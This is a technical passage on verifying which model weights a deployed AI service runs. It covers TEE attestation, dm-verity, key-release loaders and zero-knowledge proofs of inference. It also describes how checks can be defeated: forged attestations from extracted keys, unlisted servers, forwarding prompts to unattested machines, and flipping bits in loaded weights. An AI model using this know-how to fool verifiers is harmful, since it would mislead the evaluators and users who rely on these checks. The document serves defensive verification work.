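Suppose the testers evaluated Q, the 4-bit copy that the developer plans to serve, and the release manifest contains its digest. A user still can't see which files the server loads. If the server runs in a TEE, the hardware signs a report of what the machine measured as it started, which is usually only the firmware and the operating system. The inference server, the program that runs the model and answers requests, reads the weights from disk afterwards. A machine that loaded Q could therefore produce the same measurements as one that loaded an untested file.

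### Tinfoil's chain from file to user

Tinfoil (2026) runs open-weight models in TEEs and has explained how its system, Modelwrap, ties the weights to the attestation. This is a provider's own account of a service it sells, but the code is open source, so others can check much of it. The process works like this:

1. Modelwrap downloads one exact version of a model from Hugging Face, compares the files with the site's checksums and packs them into a read-only disk image.
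2. It splits the image into 4 KB blocks and builds a Merkle tree over them. The 32-byte root represents all the weights and configuration files.
3. Tinfoil writes the root into a configuration file and puts that file's digest on the kernel command line, a short line of settings that the core of the operating system receives when it starts.
4. As the machine starts, the processor measures the firmware, the kernel and the command line.
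5. The start-up software checks that the configuration file matches the digest on the command line.
6. A part of the Linux kernel called dm-verity checks every block that the inference server reads from the image against the root. If a block doesn't match, the server gets an error instead of the data.
7. The user's software compares the attestation with a reference value that Tinfoil has published, and sends the prompt only if they match.

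The configuration file in step 3 comes from Tinfoil's documentation, while the company's article puts the root directly on the command line. In both versions, the hardware measurement depends on the root before the machine reads any weights.

If somebody who controls the host computer changed one weight on the disk, the digest of the block containing it would no longer match the tree, and the server would get an error when it read that block. If the attacker also rebuilt the tree and put the new root in the configuration file, the file would no longer match the command line. Changing the command line as well would change the processor's measurement, and the user's software would refuse to connect. Android phones have used dm-verity in the same way since 2013 to catch changes to their system software.

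Each 4 KB block of the tree holds 128 digests, so the tree adds about 1/128, or 0.8%, to the size of the image. A 140 GB model has about 34 million blocks, but only four levels of the tree lie between any of them and the root.

Tinfoil has to package each model version once, which took 13 minutes and 25 seconds for Kimi K2, a 554 GB model. Loading a model from a fast disk takes about 80% longer with dm-verity's checks. The checks end once the weights are in the GPU's memory, so the model then runs at full speed.

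### Where the reference value comes from

Tinfoil keeps each configuration file in a public GitHub repository. When it releases a new version, an automated job builds the machine image, calculates the measurements that the hardware should report, signs them through Sigstore and records them in a public transparency log.

For an open-weight model, anyone can download the same version from Hugging Face, run Modelwrap and compare the root with Tinfoil's. For a private model, only people with the weights can do this. Other users can check whether the root changes, which would expose a silent replacement but wouldn't tell them which model they started with.

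An evaluator could link the test result to the weights a server loads by recording the dm-verity root hash with the result. The root digest from an OMS signature would not work, because OMS hashes the model's files and dm-verity hashes a disk image containing them, so the two values differ even if every weight is the same. The evaluation record should include both, or someone who has the files will have to calculate the missing one later.

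In Tinfoil's shared service, the user's software verifies a router, which runs in its own TEE, and the router verifies the model's server. The router's code fixes which repository belongs to each model name, but the router accepts the latest release in that repository. If Tinfoil published a release with different weights, verification would still succeed for a user who checked only the router. The public log and the router's list of verified releases would show the change, so a user who wants the evaluated version has to compare the release with the one they expect.

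### What the user's software checks

A matching measurement is worth little if the report is old or comes from another machine. Cohere's *Remote Attestation* describes the checks for its encrypted model service, which a customer such as a hospital might use. A program on the customer's side runs them before it sends any data:

| Check | What the program looks at | What could happen without it |
|---|---|---|
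| Certificate chain | Whether the signature leads back to the chip's manufacturer | Ordinary software could imitate a TEE. |
| Freshness | Whether the report answers a new random number, called a nonce, or is only minutes old | The operator could replay a report from last month. |
| CPU report | Whether the digests of the firmware, kernel and other software match the reference values | The machine could run altered software. |
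| GPU report | Whether the GPU's firmware and driver match NVIDIA's reference values | The weights and prompts could go to an altered GPU. |
| Debug status | Whether debugging is off on the CPU and the GPU | The operator could read or change protected memory. |
| Connection key | Whether the report contains the public key that encrypts the connection | The operator could show a genuine report and send the prompt to another machine. |

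The CPU report comes from the manufacturer's system for protecting virtual machines, which is SEV-SNP on AMD machines and TDX on Intel machines. On AMD machines, Cohere's program sends the nonce and checks the CPU evidence itself. On Intel machines, an Intel service checks the evidence and issues a signed token valid for a few minutes. The customer then relies on Intel for the check as well as the chip, although Intel offers further attestations of the service's software.

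The two manufacturers also divide the measurements differently. TDX has one register for the first firmware that runs and four more for what follows, such as the kernel and the workload. Under SEV-SNP, the hardware report covers the hardware and firmware, and cloud companies usually record the kernel in a virtual TPM. A TPM (trusted platform module) is a security chip that records what a computer has loaded, and a virtual TPM imitates that chip in software.

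Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* describes its virtual TPM as managed by Google, so a customer who relies on it for the kernel's measurement has to trust Google. Cohere's AMD service runs on Microsoft's Azure cloud, where the hardware report includes a measurement of the firmware that runs the virtual TPM, so the customer can check that firmware against an approved value.

Cohere's *Verifying Your Deployment* lists the fields of the report, and none of them is a digest of the model's weights. The software measurements cover an "inference workload", which might include the weights if Cohere packages them in the same image, but Cohere doesn't specify this. A customer can therefore verify the software and still have no value to compare with an evaluation record.

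Cohere's web application shows a green shield next to a verified model. Cohere warns that nothing ties the shield to the customer's own connection, so the customer should rely on the program that checks the evidence and on the attestation certificate that comes with every response.

### What the GPU report covers

The GPU's report doesn't identify the model, even though the GPU does most of the model's calculations. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* includes entries for the versions of the driver and the VBIOS, the firmware that starts the GPU, and for whether the measurements match NVIDIA's reference values, which NVIDIA publishes online. A wiki page of the IETF, an internet standards organisation, shows entries for GPU drivers, VBIOS versions, and firmware for network cards and switches.

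The GPU's attestation report describes the hardware and the software that operates it. The weights are loaded later, as ordinary data, so two GPUs with the same firmware can hold different models and produce matching measurements. The digest of the weights therefore has to come from the CPU side. The GPU report adds evidence that the weights and prompts went to a genuine GPU with its protections switched on.

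The CPU and GPU reports also have to be connected. Tinfoil's start-up software checks every GPU and stops the machine if one fails. Users verify only the CPU report and rely on the measured start-up software to have checked the GPUs. Intel's service instead accepts the CPU and GPU evidence together, passes the GPU part to NVIDIA and puts both results in one token.

A GPU check can fail without any tampering. Google Cloud warns of a fault that makes its machines' measurements differ from the reference values. Restarting the operating system doesn't fix it, so customers have to stop the machine completely and start it again.

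### Hashing the weights as they load

An operator can also leave the weights out of the start-up measurement and add their digest later. BlindLlama, an older system, did this with a Trusted Platform Module (TPM). According to BlindLlama's *Trusted Platform Modules (TPMs)*, the server stored digests of the weights, the server code and the connection's certificate in the TPM, which then signed them.

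Software can add entries to a TPM register but can't set it to a chosen value. The TPM hashes the old value together with each new entry and keeps the result. If a server recorded another model's digest and then recorded Q's, the register would hold H(H(start, other), Q) instead of H(start, Q). The server could not remove the earlier entry without restarting. According to Google Cloud, Intel's TDX has a similar register that programs can extend while the machine runs. An inference server could record the digest of its weights there.

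*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) proposes a related method in which the TEE hashes the weights once at start-up and signs the digest together with the verifier's nonce. Later attestations refer to the same digest, so the TEE doesn't have to rehash the model for every answer. Schnabl and colleagues' TEE goes further and stops if the digest differs from the audited one.

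These methods are more flexible than committing to a root in advance, because one machine image can load many models and the attestation identifies whichever one it loaded. But the TPM or TEE signs whatever digest the program gives it, so a verifier has to know that the program hashes the right files.

The program must also hash the copy it uses. If it hashes a file and then reads the file again to load it, someone who controls the disk could replace the file in between. Tinfoil gives this as its reason for not relying on a signature check at start-up. With dm-verity, the kernel checks the data as it reads it. A server that hashes the weights at start-up can get the same protection by first copying them into protected memory, if it has enough.

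### Anthropic's loader

Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs published a design in June 2025 that uses attestation to decide who may decrypt a model. Its main purpose is to prevent theft of the weights and keep users' data private. Their *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) sets out the general principles, and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) describes the version Anthropic was working on.

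The developer stores the weights encrypted. A small program called the loader runs in its own virtual machine, and a TPM measures that machine as it starts. The loader sends an attestation and a new public key to a keyserver. If the measurements match the approved values, the keyserver encrypts the decryption key so that only this loader can read it. The loader then decrypts the weights and passes them to the GPU or other accelerator.

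Most of Anthropic's inference software stays outside the protected machine, where engineers can change it often. The loader runs programs at this software's request, but only if Anthropic's secure build server has signed them. The signature is supposed to ensure that several engineers have reviewed the code.

Anthropic describes this signature check for programs, not for weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also recommend writing the loader to work with many models, so that engineers have to change and review it less often. An attestation of the loader would therefore look the same whether the loader then loaded C, Q or an untested checkpoint. It can establish whether a machine may receive the weights, but not which weights the machine received.

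The encryption limits which weights the server can load, since the loader can decrypt only files for which it has a key. If the developer used a different key for every release and encryption that detects changes, the keyserver's log would show which releases each machine could open. A simpler change would be for the loader to hash the decrypted weights and add the digest to its attestation. Neither change would require new hardware.

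Whoever runs the keyserver decides which software to trust. If the developer runs it, outsiders have to take the developer's word for the result. Anthropic was exploring arrangements in which other parties check the code and run their own keyservers. An evaluator with its own keyserver could release the key only for the version it had tested.

Outsiders would also need to inspect the loader, as they would the audit software in a TEE. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend giving every party access to the source code, and describe rebuilding the program from it as one way to check the finished file.

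The hardware available in 2025 limited the design. Anthropic noted that not every accelerator fully supported confidential computing and methods for sharing encrypted memory with an accelerator weren't well established. It planned to rely on its cloud providers for physical security and for the hypervisor, the software that separates virtual machines. Anthropic described the work as an early sketch and said it was too soon to predict what features would result.

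NVIDIA has since published a configuration template, *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template*, in which the key service releases a key only after receiving acceptable evidence from the GPU as well as the CPU.

### Who can check

The designs give different people the means to check the weights:

| System | How it ties the weights to the attestation | Who can check the weights |
|---|---|---|
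| Tinfoil, open-weight model | The measured configuration contains the root, and dm-verity checks every read | Anyone who downloads the model |
| Tinfoil, private model | The same | The owner; users can see only whether the root has changed |
| BlindLlama | The server adds the weights' digest to the TPM | Users who know the expected digest |
| Pattern Labs and Anthropic | The keyserver gives the decryption key only to an approved loader | The keyserver's operator, in part |
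| Cohere | The report has no separate entry for the weights | Nobody from the listed fields alone; customers can check the software |

Most people who use the leading closed models can't run any of these checks. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI systems in use, reports that the model-hosting services Google Vertex AI and Amazon Bedrock don't offer TEE-protected inference through their APIs. Both companies do rent out the underlying technology to customers who build their own systems. The survey also found no documented confidential inference at Anthropic or OpenAI, so Anthropic's 2025 design had not become a feature customers could verify.

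*Beyond Training* says the technology is close enough that companies could comply within two or three years if a regulator required it. This seems reasonable for a model that fits on one machine. The developer would also have to publish a digest of the model's weights. Otherwise, the attestation would prove only that the server had loaded some particular private file.

### What protected GPUs cost

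Protected GPUs calculate at almost full speed. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) tested NVIDIA's B300 and found that multiplying large tables of numbers, the main work of a language model, ran at 99.8% of the normal speed. Protection slows the system when data or commands pass between the protected virtual machine and the GPU, because the hardware has to encrypt them.

In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured about 12 microseconds of extra time for each command sent to a B200. In one test, the server sent about 185 commands each time it generated the next token for a group of conversations. This added about 2.3 milliseconds to a step that normally took 4.5, making it about 50% longer. Bundling the commands in software avoids most of this delay.

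*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) compared protected and ordinary runs of two models on the older H100. It reports throughput losses of 17.7% and 21.1%, calculated as a share of the slower, protected rate. The table below calculates them as a share of the ordinary rate instead.

| Hardware | Model and conditions | Throughput lost | Measured by |
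|---|---|---|---|
| One H100 | Mistral-7B | 15% | Wang and colleagues |
| One H100 | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 17.5% | Wang and colleagues |
| One B200 | Qwen3-8B, standard software | 34–39% | Asad and Grunseid |
| One B200 | Qwen2.5-72B, modified software | Under 1% in most tests, 6.5% at worst | Asad and Grunseid |
| Eight B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, modified software, long answers | About 3% | Asad and Grunseid |
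| B300 | GPT-OSS-120B, light traffic | 1% | Yin and Wang |
| B300 | Gemma-4-26B, heavier use | 28% | Yin and Wang |

The H100 results are well above NVIDIA's figure of less than 5% for that chip. They don't necessarily contradict it, since the loss depends heavily on the software, as the B200 tests show. Yin and Wang reduced the loss for one model from 21% to 9% by turning off a single scheduling option that normally saves time but slows down protected GPUs. Most of their B300 results come from single runs, so small differences between them mean little.

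The loss also depends on the length of the answers. On eight B200s, Asad and Grunseid measured a loss of about 14% when the model wrote 256-token answers and about 1% when it wrote 2,048-token answers. An operator that tunes its software and mainly produces long answers can expect to lose a few percent of its capacity, while one that installs standard software and switches on the protection could lose a third.

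Loading also takes longer. Yin and Wang needed 287 seconds to load GPT-OSS-120B's 59 GiB of weights onto a protected B300 with the default software. They cut this to 8.4 seconds by preparing several encrypted channels in advance and using them in parallel, which makes it much easier to restart a server after a fault or a new release. Asad and Grunseid didn't measure how long attestation itself takes.

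### Models that need several machines

The evidence of which weights a server has loaded is weaker when the model is spread over more than one machine, as a model of several terabytes has to be. A trillion-parameter model at 16 bits takes up 2 TB, which is more than eight B200s can hold with 183 GB of usable memory each. Eight B300s have about 2.3 TB in total, which leaves little room for users' conversations.

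Even within one machine, the attestation leaves out part of the system. On a B300 machine, the operator can give a customer one, two, four or eight GPUs, which exchange data through switches that all the customers share. Yin and Wang found that customers could verify their GPUs but not the software that sets up the switches or the tables that route the data. A software fault on the host also kept Yin and Wang from testing calculations across all eight GPUs. Pattern Labs and Anthropic left the connections between accelerators out of their paper.

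Connections between machines are harder still. GPUs in different machines normally exchange data directly through their network cards. NVIDIA's confidential mode blocks this, so the data must pass through the CPU on both sides and cross an encrypted link to each GPU. Asad and Grunseid explain why this should be slower but didn't measure the slowdown. A newer standard called TDISP could bring network cards and GPUs inside the same protected area, but the hardware and software they tested didn't yet support it. These gaps help explain why *AViD Workshop 2026* describes current TEEs as generally unsuitable for frontier models.

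The user also needs evidence from every machine. If four machines each hold a quarter of the model, an accurate report from one doesn't show what the other three have loaded. The user's software could check all four, or it could check one machine whose measured software verifies the rest, as Tinfoil's router does for its model servers.

Modelwrap's method could simplify this, because dm-verity checks only the blocks that a machine reads. All four machines could use one image of the whole model and report the same root, even though each reads only its own quarter. If the developer instead makes a separate image for each machine, the release manifest has to list four roots and record how the pieces fit together.

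## What can still be wrong when the hardware attestation is valid?

A server that is supposed to hold Q, the evaluated 4-bit copy, can pass every check by the user's software and still return answers from other weights. Passing means that the signature leads back to the chip's manufacturer, the report is fresh, and the measurements match the reference values. Somebody may still have forged the report with a stolen key, changed the weights after the server loaded them, or passed the request to another machine. The measured software may also do something that its reviewers missed.

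### How a stolen key produces a valid report

A server chip signs attestations with a key that it derives from a secret in the hardware, and the manufacturer issues a certificate for that key. The user's software accepts any report signed with that key, which is reasonable as long as the key never leaves the protected hardware.

An operator who extracts the key can sign a report about a machine that doesn't exist. The report can contain Q's digest, the published reference values, the nonce the user just sent and the public key of an unprotected server. Every check passes because each compares an entry in the report with an expected value, and the operator chose the entries. A key from one machine is enough to forge reports for a whole fleet.

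### What researchers have broken

In autumn 2025, academics published three attacks that require access to the inside of a server. Two of them, WireTap and Battering RAM, worked on servers with DDR4, an older generation of memory. Intel acknowledges that both can expose the attestation keys of SGX, its older TEE, which usually protects one program rather than a whole virtual machine. KU Leuven, whose researchers helped develop Battering RAM, reports that the attack leaves no trace and uses a device that cost less than 50 euros.

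The third attack, TEE.fail, also works on DDR5, the newer generation of memory. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) extracted an attestation key from a fully updated Intel machine and could then sign SGX and TDX reports that no TEE had produced. Their equipment cost under $1,000, while earlier work had put the price of such a set-up at about $170,000.

The researchers also passed NVIDIA's attestation while running GPU work without any protection, by presenting a genuine GPU report from a different computer. A user normally relies on the CPU's attestation to show that the GPU belongs to the same machine, so a forged CPU report undermines the GPU's report too. On AMD's newest chips, they extracted signing keys that belonged to a program inside a protected virtual machine. That broke the secrecy of the virtual machine's memory, which is different from forging AMD's attestations.

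In *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, Goodin (2025) reported that TEEs withstand a compromised operating system but fall to cheap physical attacks. By 2026, the claim about operating systems was too generous, at least for AMD. In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) used software alone to extract the root secret of AMD's Milan server chips, the first generation with SEV-SNP.

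AMD's protection against outdated firmware depends on that secret. The chip hashes the root secret repeatedly, using fewer rounds for newer firmware versions, and gives the firmware only the result. If version 10 receives a value hashed 245 times, version 9 receives one hashed 246 times. An attacker who breaks into version 9 can't reverse the last hash to get version 10's value, so they can't sign as version 10. But anyone who has the root secret can calculate the value for any version and sign a report as if the chip were running the latest firmware.

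| Attack | Hardware | Access needed | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Intel SGX with DDR4 | Inside of the server | Secrecy of protected memory, including attestation keys |
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 | Brief or limited access to the motherboard | Secrecy and integrity of protected memory |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP with DDR5 | Inside of the server and control of its operating system | Intel's attestation keys, NVIDIA's attestation as a result, and secrecy on AMD |
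| Fabricked | AMD SEV-SNP | Control of the motherboard's firmware | Secrecy of protected memory and authenticity of reports |
| Shen and Qin's attack | AMD Milan chips | Control of the host's software and firmware | Authenticity of reports for every firmware version |

The entry for Fabricked is based on Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections*, which points out that AMD's threat model treats motherboard firmware as untrusted because cloud providers control it. All five entries describe demonstrations by researchers, not incidents at a model provider.

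### How the manufacturers replied

Intel and AMD replied that they do not promise their TEEs will stop physical attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's earlier position. AMD wrote in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigation, and gave the same answer to a related attack in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*. According to SecurityWeek, Intel also pointed to a memory-encryption feature in some of its processors and urged customers to physically secure their machines. The Battering RAM researchers confirmed that no software or firmware update can fix the weakness.

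AMD sometimes fixes problems it considers out of scope. In December 2025 it released updates for a firmware flaw that required physical access to exploit. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes the updates as additional protection.

AMD's reply to Shen and Qin is harder to defend. Their attack needs no physical access and starts from the host, which customers aren't supposed to have to trust. AMD answered in April 2026 that no action seemed necessary, because the attack first has to exploit a flaw that was already public. But AMD had addressed that flaw by letting customers check the firmware version in the attestation, and anyone with the root secret can forge that version. A cautious verifier could refuse all reports from Milan chips.

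### When the operator is the suspect

Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, rejects the manufacturers' defence that physical attacks are out of scope, arguing that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) explains that the manufacturers' published threat models exclude only some physical attacks. Memory encryption covers passive ones, such as reading removed memory chips, but the threat models exclude active tampering with a running machine.

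Who is right depends on whom the user distrusts. A hospital that rents a server from a large cloud company may worry mainly about hackers and dishonest administrators. It can reasonably rely on the company's physical security, and Rezabek and colleagues argue that a cloud provider would lose far more in reputation and revenue by tampering with its own machines than it could gain.

The argument is much weaker when the question is whether a developer serves the model that outsiders evaluated. A developer that owns the data centre controls the doors, the maintenance staff and the servers, and it is also the organisation that the attestation is supposed to check. Renting from a separate cloud company helps, since the developer would then need that company's cooperation, but some developers are cloud companies themselves.

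Research designs often make the same assumption as the manufacturers. *PAL*M* (2026), which uses Intel and NVIDIA hardware to attest properties of large models, excludes tampering with the memory connection and physically swapping GPUs from its threat model. Its attestations could still protect against an intruder who has taken over the host's software, but they wouldn't settle a dispute with the host's owner.

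### A stolen key can also unlock the weights

An extracted key also endangers developers. Under the Weight Custody Manifest, OPAQUE's standard for encrypted weights, a key broker releases the decryption key much as the keyserver does in Anthropic's design. According to Pogorelec, the broker first gives the customer's protected program a single-use challenge, and the model's builder can require evidence from the GPU as well as the CPU. The broker then checks the certificates, signatures, revocation lists and freshness before it releases the key.

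The builder can withdraw access later if conditions change, but that can't recover weights that somebody has already copied.

An attacker who extracts a signing key from the protected hardware can sign reports that these checks can't distinguish from real ones, and OPAQUE acknowledges this limit. The attacker could then receive the decryption key on an ordinary computer and read the weights. Checking the revocation list helps only after somebody has noticed that the signing key was stolen.

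OPAQUE says it has run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers in two public clouds. Outsiders can reproduce much less, because the 91 checks in the public test suite use synthetic certificates and never verify a GPU's signature.

### After the weights are in memory

An attestation describes what a machine measured at a particular moment. Some services also reuse the result. Prem, which offers models in TEEs, reuses a successful check for 30 seconds before its software requests another. Even when the check is that recent, the weights may have been loaded into memory weeks earlier.

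Suppose a server hashes Q's files when it starts. A day later, someone with control of the disk alters a file, and the inference program crashes and reloads its weights. Unless the program hashes the files again, it loads the altered file under yesterday's attestation. With dm-verity, which checks every disk read, the reload would fail. Neither method would detect a change to the weights once they are in the GPU's memory.

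Asad and Grunseid describe the weights as protected the whole time they are on the CPU, on the links and in GPU memory. *CloakLM* (2026) adds that the protection in GPU memory is access control, and that the weights there are unencrypted because decrypting them for every calculation would be too slow. Access control should stop other programs from reading or changing the weights, but if something gets past it and changes a bit, access control doesn't reveal the change.

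*GPUBreach* (2026) shows that a program running on an NVIDIA GPU can cause errors in memory that it has no permission to change. The researchers used these errors to tamper with models, steal cryptographic keys and take control of the host computer. They produced real errors on only one GPU and simulated them on others. The result doesn't establish how vulnerable a data-centre GPU is when its confidential mode is on.

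A single wrong bit can matter a great deal or hardly at all. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, changing the highest bit of the exponent turns a weight of 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸, which would probably ruin the model's answers and be noticed. Changing the lowest bit turns 0.5 into about 0.504. To add a hidden behaviour, an attacker would have to control which bits changed, which is much harder than causing random damage.

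Operators can reduce the risk by giving each customer a whole GPU, so that no other customer's program runs beside the model. They can also hash the weights in GPU memory at intervals and compare the result with the reference value, in line with Banerjee and Aarne's proposal for periodic checks. With an hourly check, a change could go unnoticed for up to an hour. The hashing program has to be part of the measured software, or an intruder could make it report the reference value even after the weights have changed.

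### Machines that the attestation leaves out

A user's software verifies only the machine it connects to. If that machine is a front end, it can present a valid attestation and then forward the prompt to an unattested server with different weights. Tinfoil's attested router avoids this by verifying each model server, but the user has to know that the router's measured code won't forward prompts to unverified servers.

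Prem's software attaches a session number to each request so that the platform can associate the request with the attested machines. Prem warns in its documentation that this doesn't prove every detail of how the back end schedules requests and shares them among servers. The reply can include the name of the model that handled the request, but Prem advises users not to treat that name as proof.

The same limit applies to groups of GPUs. Prem's verifier rejects duplicate GPUs and requires every GPU in the set to pass. But it can check only the set it receives, and an operator can have other GPUs that never appear in a report.

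Someone could also redirect a user's connection to another machine with identical measurements. Sakurai (2026) argues in *TEE Anchor* that this is harmless if the second machine is also a sound TEE, because it runs the same software. It becomes a threat if the second machine is somewhere an attacker can physically open it.

An auditor who verifies only a sample of a fleet can miss the servers running a different model. Suppose an operator has 1,000 servers and 20 of them run a cheaper model. An auditor who verifies 50 at random has about a 64% chance of finding at least one of the 20, and needs to verify about 140 for a 95% chance. These figures assume that the operator has listed all 1,000 servers. If it lists only the 980 honest ones, the auditor can verify every server on the list and find nothing, because attestations from the listed servers don't reveal the unlisted ones.

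The strongest defense is to make every user's software refuse any unverified connection, including connections behind the front end, so that an unlisted server would have no users. This protects only customers who use such software and leave its checks on, and Prem's own software has a setting that turns them off.

### What the matching digest refers to

Prem's software takes its reference values from a signed collection called Trustbase. A match therefore shows that the server runs what the signers approved. If they approved the wrong release, every machine that runs that release will pass.

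Even a correct reference value is only as reliable as the review of the source code behind it. For example, an unmeasured setting could point the inference server to another folder without changing the measurement.

Reviewers can't always get the source code. Rezabek and colleagues mention a layer of software that Microsoft's Azure cloud placed between customers' protected machines and its own systems. Before Microsoft replaced that layer with an open-source version called OpenHCL, customers could see a digest of it but couldn't match the digest to code they could inspect.

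The measurement can also leave out something important. Shen and Qin cite research from 2025 in which the attestation was accurate about everything it measured, but a malicious host still added its own code to a protected machine's operating system through configuration data that the start-up measurement didn't cover.

Defenders answer with open source code, builds that anyone can reproduce, and outside audits. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that a third party has verified the limits on staff access in Amazon's Nitro system, which outsiders would otherwise struggle to confirm. They also cite RAND, which recommends audited and signed code inside the TEE and protection against physical attacks for models with dangerous capabilities. Such an audit covers one version of the code, so a later release needs its own review.

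### Countermeasures and their use

A manufacturer's signature doesn't show where a machine is, so several groups have proposed that someone else vouch for its location or owner. In the simplest schemes, an organisation signs a list of the permanent identifiers of the chips it keeps in its own buildings.

| Scheme | Who vouches for the machine | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| AMD's VLEK | A cloud provider registered with AMD | Available to cloud providers |
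| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements | The machine's owner | Included in Intel's attestation software |
| Rezabek and colleagues' design | The cloud provider, through a certificate for the machine's TPM | Prototype on Google Cloud |
| TEE Anchor | Any organisation | Prototype |
| Proof of Cloud Alliance | Several independent organisations, by majority vote | Shared public registry |

In Sakurai's prototype, these checks added only about 5 milliseconds to verifying an attestation. They can also stop some forged reports. The manufacturer's certificate ties a stolen key to the chip it came from, so the user's software rejects the report if that chip isn't on the list.

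The check still passes if the organisation extracts a key from one of its own listed chips. Sakurai excludes attackers who can reach the organisation's machines, so the scheme helps against impostors but does little against a dishonest operator. The Proof of Cloud Alliance's approach is more promising against dishonest operators because outsiders can witness where a machine is before the registry accepts it. But a witness only learns where the machine was on the day of the visit, and someone could open it afterwards. Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain projects are adopting location checks or lists of approved chips.

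Firmware revocation is already part of attestation. When a manufacturer fixes a flaw, it raises the version number, and verifiers can reject machines that still report the old one. This works for flaws that an update can repair, but it wouldn't have stopped TEE.fail, which succeeded on a fully updated machine. Manufacturers can also revoke an individual chip's certificate, but Sakurai warns that this may take time, and somebody first has to discover that the key was stolen.

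Enclosures that detect tampering address the physical attacks more directly. A sealed case with sensors could record that someone had opened a server, or erase the server's keys when it was opened. *AViD Workshop 2026* calls for enclosures that at least detect and record such attacks, and describes research that monitors physical properties of the AI hardware. It presents this as a way to make covert tampering harder, because preventing it entirely is difficult. It also says that many of the methods discussed at the workshop aren't ready for use at scale.

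Independent sensors outside the servers can record power consumption and other physical signs of activity without relying on the operator's chips. According to the workshop's summary, this approach is likely to be more robust against some kinds of manipulation, and attestations alone would probably not be enough in a data centre that a hostile state controls. The readings are coarse, and researchers have only begun to test whether they can distinguish broad types of work. Sensors might reveal that a building uses far more power than its listed servers should need, but they are very unlikely to show whether one of those servers runs Q or a slightly retrained copy.

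## Can a model's answers be tied to its weights?

An attestation describes what a machine has loaded, but the reply on a user's screen may come from a different machine. Suppose the developer claims that a reply came from Q, the 4-bit copy that the evaluators tested. The developer can support this claim with a cryptographic proof that Q's weights produce that text. Someone who has the weights can instead repeat the calculation and compare the results. A tester with neither a proof nor the weights can only collect many replies and judge whether they look like Q's.

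### How FlashProve proves an answer

Anthropic released FlashProve, an open-source research prototype, on 2 November 2026. Its Frontier Red Team built it with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare, according to Help Net Security. Like the 2024 scheme for proving evaluation results, FlashProve uses zero-knowledge proofs, but its test model has 400 billion parameters where the earlier language model had 250,000. It works like this:

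1. The developer converts the model to whole-number arithmetic and replaces functions such as exponentials with lookup tables.
2. The developer encodes the weights with an error-correcting code, builds Merkle trees over the encoded values and publishes a commitment.
3. The server answers a request.
4. A program called the prover runs the whole-number model on the text and produces a proof that the committed weights give the stated result.
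5. The user's software checks the proof against the commitment, the prompt and the reply. It needs neither the weights nor a GPU.

The code in step 2 makes a false weight detectable from a few samples. Suppose a model has two weights, 3 and 5. The developer treats them as the line 3 + 5x and records its height at eight positions: 3, 8, 13, 18, 23, 28, 33 and 38. If a cheater changes the 5 to a 6, the heights become 3, 9, 15, 21, 27, 33, 39 and 45, and seven of the eight differ. For a million weights encoded as two million values, changing one weight changes more than half the values. A check of 20 random positions would miss the change less than once in a million tries.

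Random tests also save the verifier from repeating the model's calculations. Multiplying two tables with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns normally takes a billion multiplications. To check a claimed product, a verifier can multiply both sides of the equation by one random list of 1,000 numbers and compare the results, which takes about three million. If the product is wrong, the results almost certainly differ. FlashProve's verifier doesn't have the weights, so its tests are more elaborate, but they use randomness in a similar way. The random choices come from a hash of the earlier parts of the proof, so the prover can't simply pick convenient ones.

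Unlike the 2024 scheme, FlashProve needs no secret set-up numbers that somebody has to delete. It mixes random values into the encoded weights so that the samples in a proof don't reveal the weights. This masking works for only a limited number of proofs. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, puts the limit at 688,127 batches of proofs per commitment, or about 16.5 million requests at 24 requests per batch. A service that proved a million replies a day would have to publish a new commitment to the same weights about every 16 days. An evaluation record that contained only the first commitment would soon stop matching the one in use, so the developer would also have to show that each new commitment covers the evaluated artifact.

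### The test on Llama 4 Maverick

Anthropic tested FlashProve on a third party's 4-bit release of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. Maverick is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of many alternative blocks, called experts. It therefore uses about 17 billion of its 400 billion parameters per token, and the prover has to process only those.

| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
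| Preparing the commitment | About 39 minutes |
| Size of the commitment a user downloads | 6.5 MB |
| Proving speed on one H100 with 24 CPU cores | About 110 tokens per second |
| Size of the proof for a 1,024-token request | About 19 MB |
| Checking a proof on 24 CPU threads | About 17 seconds |
| Checking a proof on one CPU thread | About 21 seconds |
| GPU time compared with the vLLM baseline | About 72 times, and 94 times at the heaviest load |

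At 110 tokens per second, a 1,024-token request takes about nine seconds of GPU time. But the prover handled 24 requests in one 223-second batch, so a user would wait almost four minutes for a proof.

The baseline was vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, serving an 8-bit version of Maverick on eight H100s. The baseline measured only prompt processing, in which the model processes the whole prompt at once. Generating a reply one token at a time uses more GPU time per token, so the overhead should be lower for a service that mostly generates long replies, though probably still far too high for a popular service to prove every reply.

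### Why ordinary replies fail the exact check

Anthropic's researchers also compared 192 replies from ordinary floating-point software with the whole-number model's top choices. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that no reply matched at every position. The researchers scored these replies without making full proofs.

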